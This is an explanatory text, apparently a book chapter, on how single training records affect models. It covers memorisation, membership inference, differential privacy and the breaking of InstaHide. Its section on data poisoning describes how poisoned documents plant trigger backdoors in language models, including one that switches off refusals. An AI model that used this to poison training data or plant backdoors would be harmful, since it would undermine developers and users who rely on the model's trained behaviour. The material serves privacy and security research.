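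Testing such estimates requires retraining with many seeds, because random variation between runs can make an accurate estimate look inaccurate. *LoRIF* (2026) used a version of GPT-2 and a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one, for a total of 2,550 runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects for random variation between runs by estimating how well predictions and retraining would agree without it.

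### How long a model remembers one record

Influence functions estimate a record's effect on a finished model, but that effect can rise and fall during training. Researchers can track it with a canary, an artificial record they add to the training data to measure how much of that record leaks. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, and trained a model of about 600,000 weights on it. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the model completed the number.

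To measure weaker memories, they insert a random number and rank every number they could have inserted by the probability the model gives it. A canary's exposure is

$$\log_2(\text{number of possibilities}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

With a billion possible numbers, the maximum exposure is about 30, which means that the model assigns the inserted number a higher probability than any other. A number that the model has not memorised typically has an exposure of 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

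The canary appeared once in the dataset, but training used it once in every pass through the data. In a test on a tenth of the news text, exposure jumped after each batch that contained the canary, then fell gradually until the next such batch. Exposure reached 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third.

The same test gave a reassuring result for Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Google trained the model on billions of word sequences, and it showed no measurable memorization of a canary that appeared about once in a billion sequences. Even when Carlini and colleagues inserted a canary 10,000 times, its exposure was only 10, too low for them to extract it.

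Jagielski and colleagues studied how quickly the drop happens. They trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text, in a single pass, and gave it one batch of random-token canaries, some with as many as 100 copies. Exposure rose to about 2 and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. Their model and Speck and Shepard's were about the same size, and both models lost nearly all detectable trace of text that appeared once, early in training.

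Other models took longer to forget. In a speech recogniser, the exposure of canaries with 20 copies fell from 14 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps, and to about 2 after another 40,000. After an image classifier was trained on ten copies of each test image in one batch, an attack could still tell many of those images from unused ones tens of thousands of steps later. Models forgot repeated records more slowly than single ones, and difficult images more slowly than easy ones.

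Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting to the random choice of later records, and prove this for the simple task of estimating an average by gradient descent. In their proof, two runs start at the same point, take their first step on different records, and then continue on random samples. The bound on how well anyone can tell the two results apart shrinks in proportion to the number of later steps, but it is larger if the first record was unusual.

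They also built an example in which a record's effect never fades. A clustering algorithm sorts three groups of points into two clusters, so it must merge two of the groups. One outlier determines which two, and adding more data afterwards does not change this. An attacker who saw the result could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present. Training on more data therefore doesn't guarantee forgetting, although all the deep networks they tested did forget. They acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't prove that no trace of a record remains.

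### Single records in larger models

Researchers cannot retrain a model with billions of weights for each record, but they can test many records in one training run. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. They randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, a model's performance on the texts left out shows how it would have done on the others without training on them. This comparison measures the average effect of a copy across many texts, but the effect of any particular text could be much larger or smaller.

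In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised average accuracy on three of the sets of test questions. Other signs of memorisation required more copies. The larger model had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but it reproduced them word for word only from about 16. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, describes similar evidence that verbatim memorisation requires repetition.

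Attacks also worked better when the attacker already knew more. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of its details could work out a missing one nearly every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name succeeded much less often.

The larger model memorised texts from fewer copies than the smaller one. Increasing the training data from 100 to 500 billion tokens reduced memorisation of nearly every kind of inserted text. A developer who makes both the model and the dataset larger therefore can't tell from size alone whether one record will affect the model more or less.

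Timing mattered, as it had in the smaller models. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-weight model had not memorised them. Inserting the copies during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them across the whole run. They recommend placing sensitive data early, which would help the people in those records, although some records always have to come last.

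Memorisation can look stronger than it is when a model could have predicted the text anyway. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models of about 3 billion weights on book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. Before training, the researchers scored the excerpts with a model trained only on web pages and removed any that it already seemed able to predict.

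Fine-tuning exposes a record more than pretraining does, because the dataset is smaller and the model trains on it last and several times over. In one experiment, *TRAP* fine-tuned models with up to a billion weights on invented files about job applicants. Each applicant had a portal number set by a hidden rule from details in the file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they linked each number to the applicant's name and application ID instead, and could repeat some numbers without seeing the file.

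The researchers then mixed in a few files with a question about the applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the text. The models memorised these numbers most strongly when such files were rare among easier ones. Stopping training at the best validation score reduced memorisation but didn't eliminate it, because that score is an average and a few unpredictable numbers barely affect it.

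### When removing one copy changes little

All these experiments count exact copies, but real datasets also contain many near-copies, such as edited reposts and form letters. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how near-copies affect counterfactual memorisation. They measured how much training on each record lowers a model's average loss on that record and on every other record. The effect on the record itself, called self-influence, is the same as counterfactual memorisation. They used 1,000 unique questions with answers, plus another 100 in five versions each, the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 times, including each of the 1,500 records in each run with a probability of one half.

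| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true answer, from 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Self-influence was almost three times lower for records with near-duplicates, yet the models reproduced the answers in those records about five times as closely. Self-influence was lower for the same reason that duplicated photos get lower scores. In 15 out of 16 cases, a model trained without one version of a record had still trained on at least one of the other four.

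Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. The model's loss on one photo depended as much on a near-duplicate as on the photo itself. For unique question-and-answer records, the most influential record had on average nine times the influence of the second most influential, compared with 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. A low ratio can therefore help reveal hidden copies.

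Near-copies can reveal personal details even when their wording differs. Attackers recovered such details from models that Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. With many versions of each biography, attackers who knew only a name did better against the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies.

For someone like Alice, whose friends repeat her news in a group chat, a low self-influence score for her own message is poor evidence that her secret is safe.

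Extraction tests can also make the opposite mistake of suggesting that a model depends on a record when it doesn't. A model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may have learned a common placeholder name rather than a particular document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) tests for this by checking whether the model also gives the ending a high probability after unrelated openings. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, this was true of 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorised. Even in a collection of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, the share was about 40%.

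Tiwari and colleagues tested whether their score reflects what a model learned from a particular sequence by removing 50 sequences from a training set, one at a time, and retraining a small GPT-2 model after each removal. The score correlated at 0.71 with the measured effect of removal. It can identify stock phrases with little computation, but it does not handle near-duplicates. If ten documents share an opening and a rare ending, the score will count the ending as memorised, even though removing any one of the documents might barely change the model.

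## What can one deliberately chosen record do?

An attacker who can add or alter a training record can choose it for the harm it could do, which nobody did in those experiments. Researchers call this data poisoning. The attacker may want the model to give a wrong output for one input, to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, or to leak other people's records. Developers who train on text and images from the public web have little control over who made that material.

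### One photo among 1,800

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to choose the harmful change. These functions can also estimate how slightly changing a training image's pixels would affect the loss on a test image. Koh and Liang took Inception v3, an existing image network, and trained only its last layer on 1,800 photos to tell dogs from fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test photos correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for a change to a single training photo that would make the model misclassify the test photo, and they found one for 335 (57%). The changes were invisible, so small that rounding the photo to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file would erase them. When they altered ten training photos per test photo, the attack failed on only one of the 591.

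Each of those 335 successes came from a separate training run, with a photo altered to affect one particular prediction. But in another test, a single altered photo flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog. The altered photo showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training photo.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, also retrained only the last layer of Inception v3 on dogs and fish, but they added a photo instead of altering one. To make the model mistake a particular fish for a dog, they added a photo that people would correctly label as a dog, but that the network's fixed layers represented almost exactly like the fish. When the last layer learned to call the added photo a dog, it called the fish a dog too. The attack worked on all 1,099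 test photos they tried, and it lowered overall test accuracy by only 0.2% on average.

The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 photos to fit, so it could always fit the added one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that retraining a last layer will not generally make a model this vulnerable. When they trained every layer of a smaller network, starting from pretrained weights, adding a single photo failed because the early layers stopped representing that photo and the target similarly. Adding about 50 photos, each containing a faint copy of the target, succeeded around 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful attack with correctly labelled images on deep networks trained from random weights.

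Training only the last layer fits a linear model to the descriptions the fixed layers produce. The single-photo attacks are therefore more like the regression example, in which one large record offset a million others, than like training a large model from scratch.

### A direction that clean data barely uses

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025; since revised) proves that one poisoned record can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

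Their simplest case is a linear classifier, a linear model that chooses a label by the sign of its output. Suppose that one pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every clean photo. The poisoned record has a value of $r$ at that pixel, 0 everywhere else, and the attacker's chosen label. As with Alice's unique diagnosis code, no other record affects the weight $w$ for that pixel, so training sets it to minimise

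$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + C\max(0,\; 1 - rw)$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second is the poisoned record's loss, multiplied by a constant $C$ that the developer chooses. If $r$ is greater than $1/\sqrt{C}$, the minimum is at $w = 1/r$, where the record's loss is zero and the model gives it the attacker's label. This condition does not depend on the number of clean records. A large enough value at the same pixel will push the model's prediction for any photo towards the attacker's label. Photos in which the pixel is black get exactly the same predictions as before, so testing the model on ordinary photos cannot reveal the backdoor.

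The size of the dataset does matter if the developer averages the loss over all records and keeps the penalty on weights fixed. $C$ then shrinks as the dataset grows, and the poisoned record has to grow with the square root of the number of records.

Most datasets have no completely unused direction, so the general proof uses one that the clean data barely uses. In data with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most records. The clean records can still slightly counteract the poisoned record, and the proof assumes that they all do so as strongly as they can. The required size of the poisoned record therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean records. With 1,000 clean records whose cosines with the chosen direction are at most 0.01 (a cosine of 0 is a right angle), the proof requires a poisoned record at least ten times as large as the largest clean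 one.

Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. If such a network adds no constants, doubling its input doubles its output. A trigger that is a very large multiple of the poisoned record therefore outweighs the rest of the input. The proof also assumes very wide layers and limits how far training moves the weights from their random starting values. It does not cover the transformer networks behind most language models.

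The attacker does not need to see any of the training data, whereas earlier proofs for a single poisoned record assumed an attacker who knew all of it. But the attacker does need to know:

- the number of records and a limit on their size
- the training algorithm, including its penalty on large weights
- the model's design and the range of its outputs
- for linear regression, the trained model's answers to some queries
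- for ReLU networks, how sharply the output can change near the poisoned record.

In experiments on seven public datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training records, one poisoned record was enough to make the classifiers give the attacker's label to every test input that contained the trigger. Performance on ordinary inputs changed little, though it dropped modestly in some cases. The poisoned records were much smaller than the theory requires, and on three datasets the poisoned record was no larger than the largest clean one.

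Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a developer could detect the attack. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest clean photo, so a simple check on input size would catch it. On a dataset of spam emails, both the poisoned record and the trigger were within the normal range, so the same check might miss them.

### 250 documents in a language model

A language model trains on far more data than any of these classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that data an attacker would need to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

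With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size. The models wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the usual amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The attack worked with 250 documents but failed with 100, and the study provides no evidence that a single document can plant a backdoor in a language model.

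Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. Another plausible reason is that ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it, much as the clean photos never changed the weight for the black pixel. However, when the researchers planted a different backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights and then trained it further on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

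The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this for a different kind of poison, posts in public discussions that favoured one of two named entities. At the highest dose, 0.1% of tokens, a poisoned model with 65 million weights preferred the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often. After instruction training, 7.4 points of that increase remained, about 40%. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of the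 effect.

Some kinds of attack may need more than a constant number of documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the harm that gibberish and foreign-language text in the training data did to a model's predictions on clean text. The harm depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed.

### One example as the whole dataset

A poisoned record is mixed in with many clean ones, but a developer can also train on one record alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with a maths problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. They filled every batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts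 per copy, so the model made 1,024 attempts per step, or more than a million over 1,000 steps.

After training on this one problem, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 73.6% of the problems on a standard test, up from 36.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

The choice of problem mattered little. Almost every problem Wang and colleagues tried raised the score by about 30 points or more, except those the model could hardly ever answer correctly. One effective problem asks for the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already reliably do every step except the final cube root. The answer that earned the reward, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7. Replacing one effective problem with another would often produce a model that scores about as well, so the large gain does not show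 that the model depends on that particular record's content.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar gains outside mathematics in *One Sample to Rule Them All*. Training a model with 7 billion weights on one prealgebra problem raised its average score across mathematics, the sciences and other subjects from 6.4 to 29.2. Training on a selected set of more than 1,000 problems raised it only to 25.0.

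Critics object that such training draws out abilities the model already has instead of teaching new ones. Both studies contain evidence for this. Wang and colleagues found that part of the gain came from the model learning to format its answers correctly. They also raised the test score by 27.4 points without rewarding correct answers, using only a loss term that encourages more varied output. When Li and colleagues put the prealgebra problem in the prompt as an example, without training, the average score rose to 19.4, an increase more than half as large as the one from training.

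Researchers still disagree about how far the objection applies to reinforcement learning in general. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model whose score on competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning on a large set of maths problems. Letting the original model write the solutions, but using the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The original model could evidently choose most tokens itself, but it still needed the trained model for a few important ones, and making those choices might count as new ability. The objection is stronger for training on one example, because a model can learn little mathematics from a problem it can already almost solve.

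### What differential privacy guarantees against poisoning

Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a guarantee that protects Alice's file also limits the effect of a record that an attacker designed.

Suppose that training on clean data would produce a model with a certain backdoor once in a million runs. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one poisoned record can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million. Because ε adds up across a group of records, $k$ poisoned records can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The highest possible probabilities are:

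| Poisoned records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | no limit |
| 250 | 12 in a million | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The guarantee is most useful against outcomes that would otherwise be rare. At ε = 1, adding one record could raise the frequency of an outcome from 50% of runs to as much as 82%.

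Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a similar limit for attackers with other goals. They give the attacker a cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If the expected cost is $J$ when the data are clean, then with $k$ poisoned records and δ = 0 it is at least

$$e^{-k\varepsilon} J$$

To reduce their loss function to a tenth of its original value, an attacker must poison at least 3 records at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1. If δ is positive, the protection is weaker, and enough poisoned records might reduce the loss to zero.

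Ma and colleagues also attacked two differentially private training methods. The attacks worked when the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the theory guarantees, or stronger attacks exist.

A guarantee of this kind can also show that a particular prediction will not change. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) considers models that many users train together, with all of one user's data as the unit of privacy. Suppose the model's average confidence over all possible training runs is 90% for "dog" and 10% for "fish". With $k$ poisoned users and δ = 0, the first figure can fall by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and the second can rise by at most the same factor. "Dog" is therefore certain to stay ahead as long as

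$$e^{2k\varepsilon} < \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

This holds for one poisoned user at ε = 1 and for ten at ε = 0.1, but not even for one at ε = 8. It applies to the average over training runs, so a single trained model could still get the photo wrong.

DP-SGD can help in practice even where the proven limit is weak. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which the gradients from poisoned records were larger than those from clean records and pointed in different directions. DP-SGD caps the size of each gradient, and its noise makes the difference in direction matter less.

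Developers can also limit poisoning without differential privacy. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), the most popular approach with a provable guarantee is to train many models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. If the parts do not overlap, one poisoned record can change only one model's vote.

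Differential privacy limits helpful records just as strictly as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' model would almost never score above 70% without training. If they had trained it on their one problem with differential privacy at ε = 1, with neighbouring datasets defined by adding or removing a record, it would still almost never have scored above 70%.

The unit of privacy matters as much as ε when an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents. If each document is a record, keeping the chance of the one-in-a-million backdoor below 1% requires an ε of about 0.037. If the developer instead counts each website as one record and all 250 documents come from the same site, an ε of 9 is enough. If the attacker puts each document on a different site, the required ε is again about 0.037.

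## Why judge privacy by the worst case?

Differential privacy sets its limit by the most exposed record in the least favourable dataset, even though few attackers will ever plant a record in a hospital's training data and few patients have a file as unusual as Alice's. A hospital might prefer to judge its model by an average. It could run the best available membership inference attack on thousands of people and release the model if the attack is right about half the time, the same as guessing.

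### Two attacks with the same score

An attack can have an average accuracy near 50% and still always be right about a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about anyone, which is the same as Attack A's average accuracy.

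Suppose an insurer tests 2 million people, half of whom were in the training data. Attack A gives the right answer for all 2,000 people in its known group and for half of the other 1,998,000. That makes 2,000 + 999,000 = 1,001,000 correct answers, or 50.05%, and Attack B gets the same number right. But the insurer learns from A for certain which of the 2,000 were patients, while B only raises a suspicion from 50% to 50.05%. A training procedure with ε = 0.002 could permit B. With δ = 0, no finite ε permits A, because the insurer could never be certain about anyone.

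Real attacks can have misleading scores too. One simple attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a classifier they had trained on 25,000 photos from CIFAR-10, using another 25,000 as non-members. It was right 60% of the time, which makes it look far more dangerous than Attack A. Yet among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should be most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been.

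The attack fails because a model has a low loss on an easy photo whether or not it was trained on that photo. The insurer wants to know whether a record was in the training data, and a low loss is poor evidence that it was, although a high loss is good evidence that it wasn't.

Researchers also summarise attacks by the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Attack A's AUC is barely above that, and lower than the loss attack's, because the AUC gives equal weight to low and high false positive rates.

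An insurer would have to use it cautiously, because most of the people it might test were never patients. Suppose it tests a million people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data, and can choose between three attacks:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | Patients it names | Others it names | Chance that a named person was a patient |
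|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 6,000 | 396,000 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 50.5% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

The most accurate attack is nearly useless to the insurer, while the least accurate is correct for nine in ten of the people it names. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The loss attack identifies no members at a rate of 0.1%.

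### Comparing a record with itself

Carlini and colleagues also built a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, which judges each record by its own standard. To test whether the hospital used Alice's record, the attacker trains many models on similar data, some with her record and some without. These are called shadow models. The attacker scores how well each one predicts her diagnosis, then fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that had her record and another to the scores of those that did not. Finally, the attacker scores the hospital's model in the same way and calculates

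$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{score} \mid \text{trained with her record})}{p(\text{score} \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

The ideal test would compare the probabilities of whole models. Nobody can calculate those, so LiRA reduces each model to one score. It assumes the scores follow one bell curve when the record is in the training data and another when it isn't, so it only has to estimate two averages and two spreads for each record.

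Suppose shadow models score 4 on average if they trained on Alice's record and 0 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. If the hospital's model scores 4, the likelihood ratio is $e^8$, or about 2,981. For a patient with a common illness, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same score of 4 then gives a ratio of 0.98, so the attacker learns almost nothing. An attack that used one threshold for everybody would treat the two patients alike.

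On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, LiRA identified about ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks did at low false positive rates. Anyone who had used those attacks to measure the same model's privacy would have underestimated the leak by a factor of about ten.

Attacks on language models often lack this comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that uncalibrated attacks cannot reliably distinguish easy text that a model never saw from difficult text that it trained on. Calibrating them takes a lot of compute, because every shadow model needs its own training run.

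In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained shadow models on web text and ran LiRA against models of the GPT-2 design with up to a billion weights. The attack did better than guessing, so pretraining on a large dataset does not make membership inference impossible, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. For many individual texts, the attack's answer depended so heavily on the randomness of training that it was no better than a coin flip.

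This is good evidence that most ordinary web text is hard to detect in a model that has trained on it in the usual way. It fits Speck and Shepard's finding that seeing a story once, early in training, had no detectable effect on the model's loss on that story. But an attack with an AUC below 0.7 can still identify a few training texts with near certainty, as Attack A demonstrates, and Alice's file is not ordinary web text.

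### The defence that names one person

Using a low false positive rate doesn't completely solve the problem, because the true positive rate is still averaged over everyone in the training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It only checks whether one particular person's record is in the dataset, and outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

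If that person is Alice, the defence exposes her completely and protects everyone else perfectly. In a standard evaluation on a dataset $D$ of members and non-members, though, every possible attack on it satisfies

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 50,000 records, the best attack beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. Testing it on a million records would make the defence look 20 times safer, without changing anything for Alice.

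Aerni and colleagues argue that an evaluation should hold the record fixed and measure error rates over many training runs, as differential privacy does. For Alice, this means measuring how often an attacker would wrongly say "in" when the hospital trained without her record. Measuring this for one person takes a great many models, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a researcher who trains 1,000 models without her record should expect only one false positive.

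To save work, auditors plant many canaries that resemble the most vulnerable records and pool the results. With 500 canaries, 64 models would provide 32,000 trials instead of 64. The pooled figure depends on the choice of canaries, because it would not measure the risk to a record more exposed than any of them.

An average measure of privacy is little help to someone deciding whether to hand over a medical file, because patients can't tell in advance whether they will be among those exposed. Those exposed are likely to include people with rare conditions, who may have the most to hide. But worst-case protection may be more than most people need. If an attack can identify 1,000 patients out of a million, the other 999,000 may get a less accurate model in return for protection against an attack that would have failed on them anyway. An average can still be useful to a regulator estimating the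 total harm a model will do, because it accounts for the number of patients exposed.

### Why the exposed records cannot simply be removed

As a compromise, the hospital could run LiRA on its own model to find the 1,000 exposed patients, then retrain without them. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) tried this with images. After they removed the images most vulnerable to an attack and retrained, other images that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack.

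For example, suppose that only two patients have a certain diagnosis code, and that one of them also stayed in hospital for an unusually long time. His record is the more exposed of the two, so the hospital removes it. His record had partly hidden the other patient's, but now she is the only one with the code, so whatever the model learns about it must come from her record.

The list can also leak information. If the hospital removes any patient whose code nobody else has, then finding one patient with a rare code in the training data reveals that at least one other patient has the same code. And removing exposed records can make the model worse, as Feldman and Zhang found when they removed the memorised images from ImageNet.

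The same effect complicates deletion requests. If the first patient asks the hospital to delete his file and the hospital retrains the model without it, the second patient loses some protection and may never hear about the deletion. A differential privacy guarantee does not weaken in this way, because it does not depend on what the other records contain.

An attacker can also make a safe record vulnerable. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that one way is to add copies of the target record with a wrong label to the training data. Suppose a patient has a common illness, which the model would predict correctly whether or not it trained on his file. If the attacker adds several copies of his file labelled "healthy", a model trained without the real file will confidently predict "healthy" for him. A model trained with the real file will be less confident, because that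 file has the correct label. The typical patient has become an outlier, and the difference in confidence between the two models is now large enough to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues made attacks on chosen records 10 to 100 times more successful by controlling less than 0.1% of the training data. An attacker who controlled half of the data could infer facts about all the other users' records with eight times the precision, without choosing a target. Few attackers could control half of a hospital's files, but a company that trains on its users' messages may accept text from anyone who opens an account.

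*Truth Serum* shows that an attacker doesn't need to write all the records other than the victim's to do harm. This answers part of a common objection to worst-case definitions. Critics often say that these definitions assume unrealistic attackers, since few insurers know every record except Alice's, and fewer still wrote them.

Past releases of anonymised data show the risk of ruling out an attacker as unrealistic. The Massachusetts agency that released medical records without names could have dismissed the idea of an attacker who knew the governor's date of birth and ZIP code. Netflix could have done the same with an attacker who already knew some of its users' film ratings. In both cases, the privacy of the release depended on what other people had made public or would make public later, which the publisher could not control.

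A worst-case limit can still greatly overstate the danger in a particular deployment. Outsiders who can only read a model's answers and cannot add training records are far weaker than the attacker in the definition. Assuming a weaker attacker is reasonable if the developer states exactly what that attacker can see and do, and has a way to enforce those limits after the model is public.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

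Developers who don't use differential privacy usually support their privacy claims by reporting that known attacks fail. A successful attack shows that the model leaks, but after a failed one the developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the attack was too weak.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences that had passed tests of this kind. They adapted LiRA to each defence and used it to measure leakage on the canaries instead of averaging over the dataset. The earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by roughly a factor of ten, and the defences ranked in a completely different order under the new tests.

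Some of the earlier tests used outdated attacks, while others used an attack that did not suit the defence. For instance, a defence can distort a model's loss so that an attack based on the loss fails, even though the model's other behaviour still reveals the record. An attacker who knows how the defence works can look for the information in that other behaviour. A fair test therefore has to assume that the attacker knows the defence, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the cipher.

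### InstaHide

InstaHide shows what can happen when a method has no definition of privacy to test against. Yangsibo Huang, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to train an image classifier on private pictures without showing them to anyone. It disguises the pictures, and ordinary training software then uses the disguised versions.

To encode a private photo, InstaHide treats it as a list of pixel values between −1 and 1. In a typical setting, it blends the photo with another private photo and two from a large public collection, using random proportions. It blends the labels of the private photos in the same way. Then it multiplies each pixel of the blend by either 1 or −1, chosen at random. The result looks like static. InstaHide makes a new encoding of each private photo in every pass through the data.

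The designers reported about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% extra computation, far better than differential privacy could offer at the time. For security, they relied on the difficulty of working out which images had gone into a blend. They conjectured that with $N$ public images and $k$ images per blend, an attacker would need time of about

$$N^{k-2}$$

With 10 million public images and six images per blend, that is $10^{28}$ steps. They also published a challenge for attackers, a set of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private photos, 50 for each.

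Nicholas Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge within a week without that search. They trained a neural network to predict whether two encodings shared a private photo, and used its predictions to group the encodings. Then they looked for the 100 photos that best fit all 5,000 encodings. At each pixel position, there are 5,000 published numbers and only 100 unknown private values. The public images act as noise, so the attacker never has to identify them. The recovered photos were recognisable but had blurred areas and shifted colours.

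In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) put the cost of the attack at less than $20, for about 12 hours on one graphics processor. He also explains why the random signs added so little privacy. If a blend contains the pixel values 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, the published version might be −0.2, −0.5 and 0.7. Anyone can drop the signs and get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so flipping signs at random hides exactly as much as publishing the absolute values would. A picture of a cat is still clearly recognizable as a cat after its pixels are replaced by their absolute values.

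The signs even made the challenge easier to break. The designers had generated them with an ordinary random number generator, and an attacker who works out such a generator's internal state can predict its later outputs. With about $4 of computing, Carlini and colleagues reversed every flip and recovered the original photos exactly. This second attack exploited a software mistake that the designers said they would correct, but the first attack did not depend on it.

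Carlini mainly criticises the InstaHide paper for not specifying what the method was supposed to prevent. An attacker can disprove a claim of differential privacy by distinguishing two neighbouring datasets more reliably than ε and δ allow. The InstaHide paper called its method private without defining the term, so no attack could disprove the claim. The challenge set a definite task, but it came out four months after the paper.

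The paper did contain a theorem about the worst case for the attacker. It proved that some lists of pixel values are hard to recover from their encodings, but it didn't show that ordinary photos are. A patient needs to know that recovery is hard for every photo, including the one easiest to recover. Differential privacy provides a guarantee of this form.

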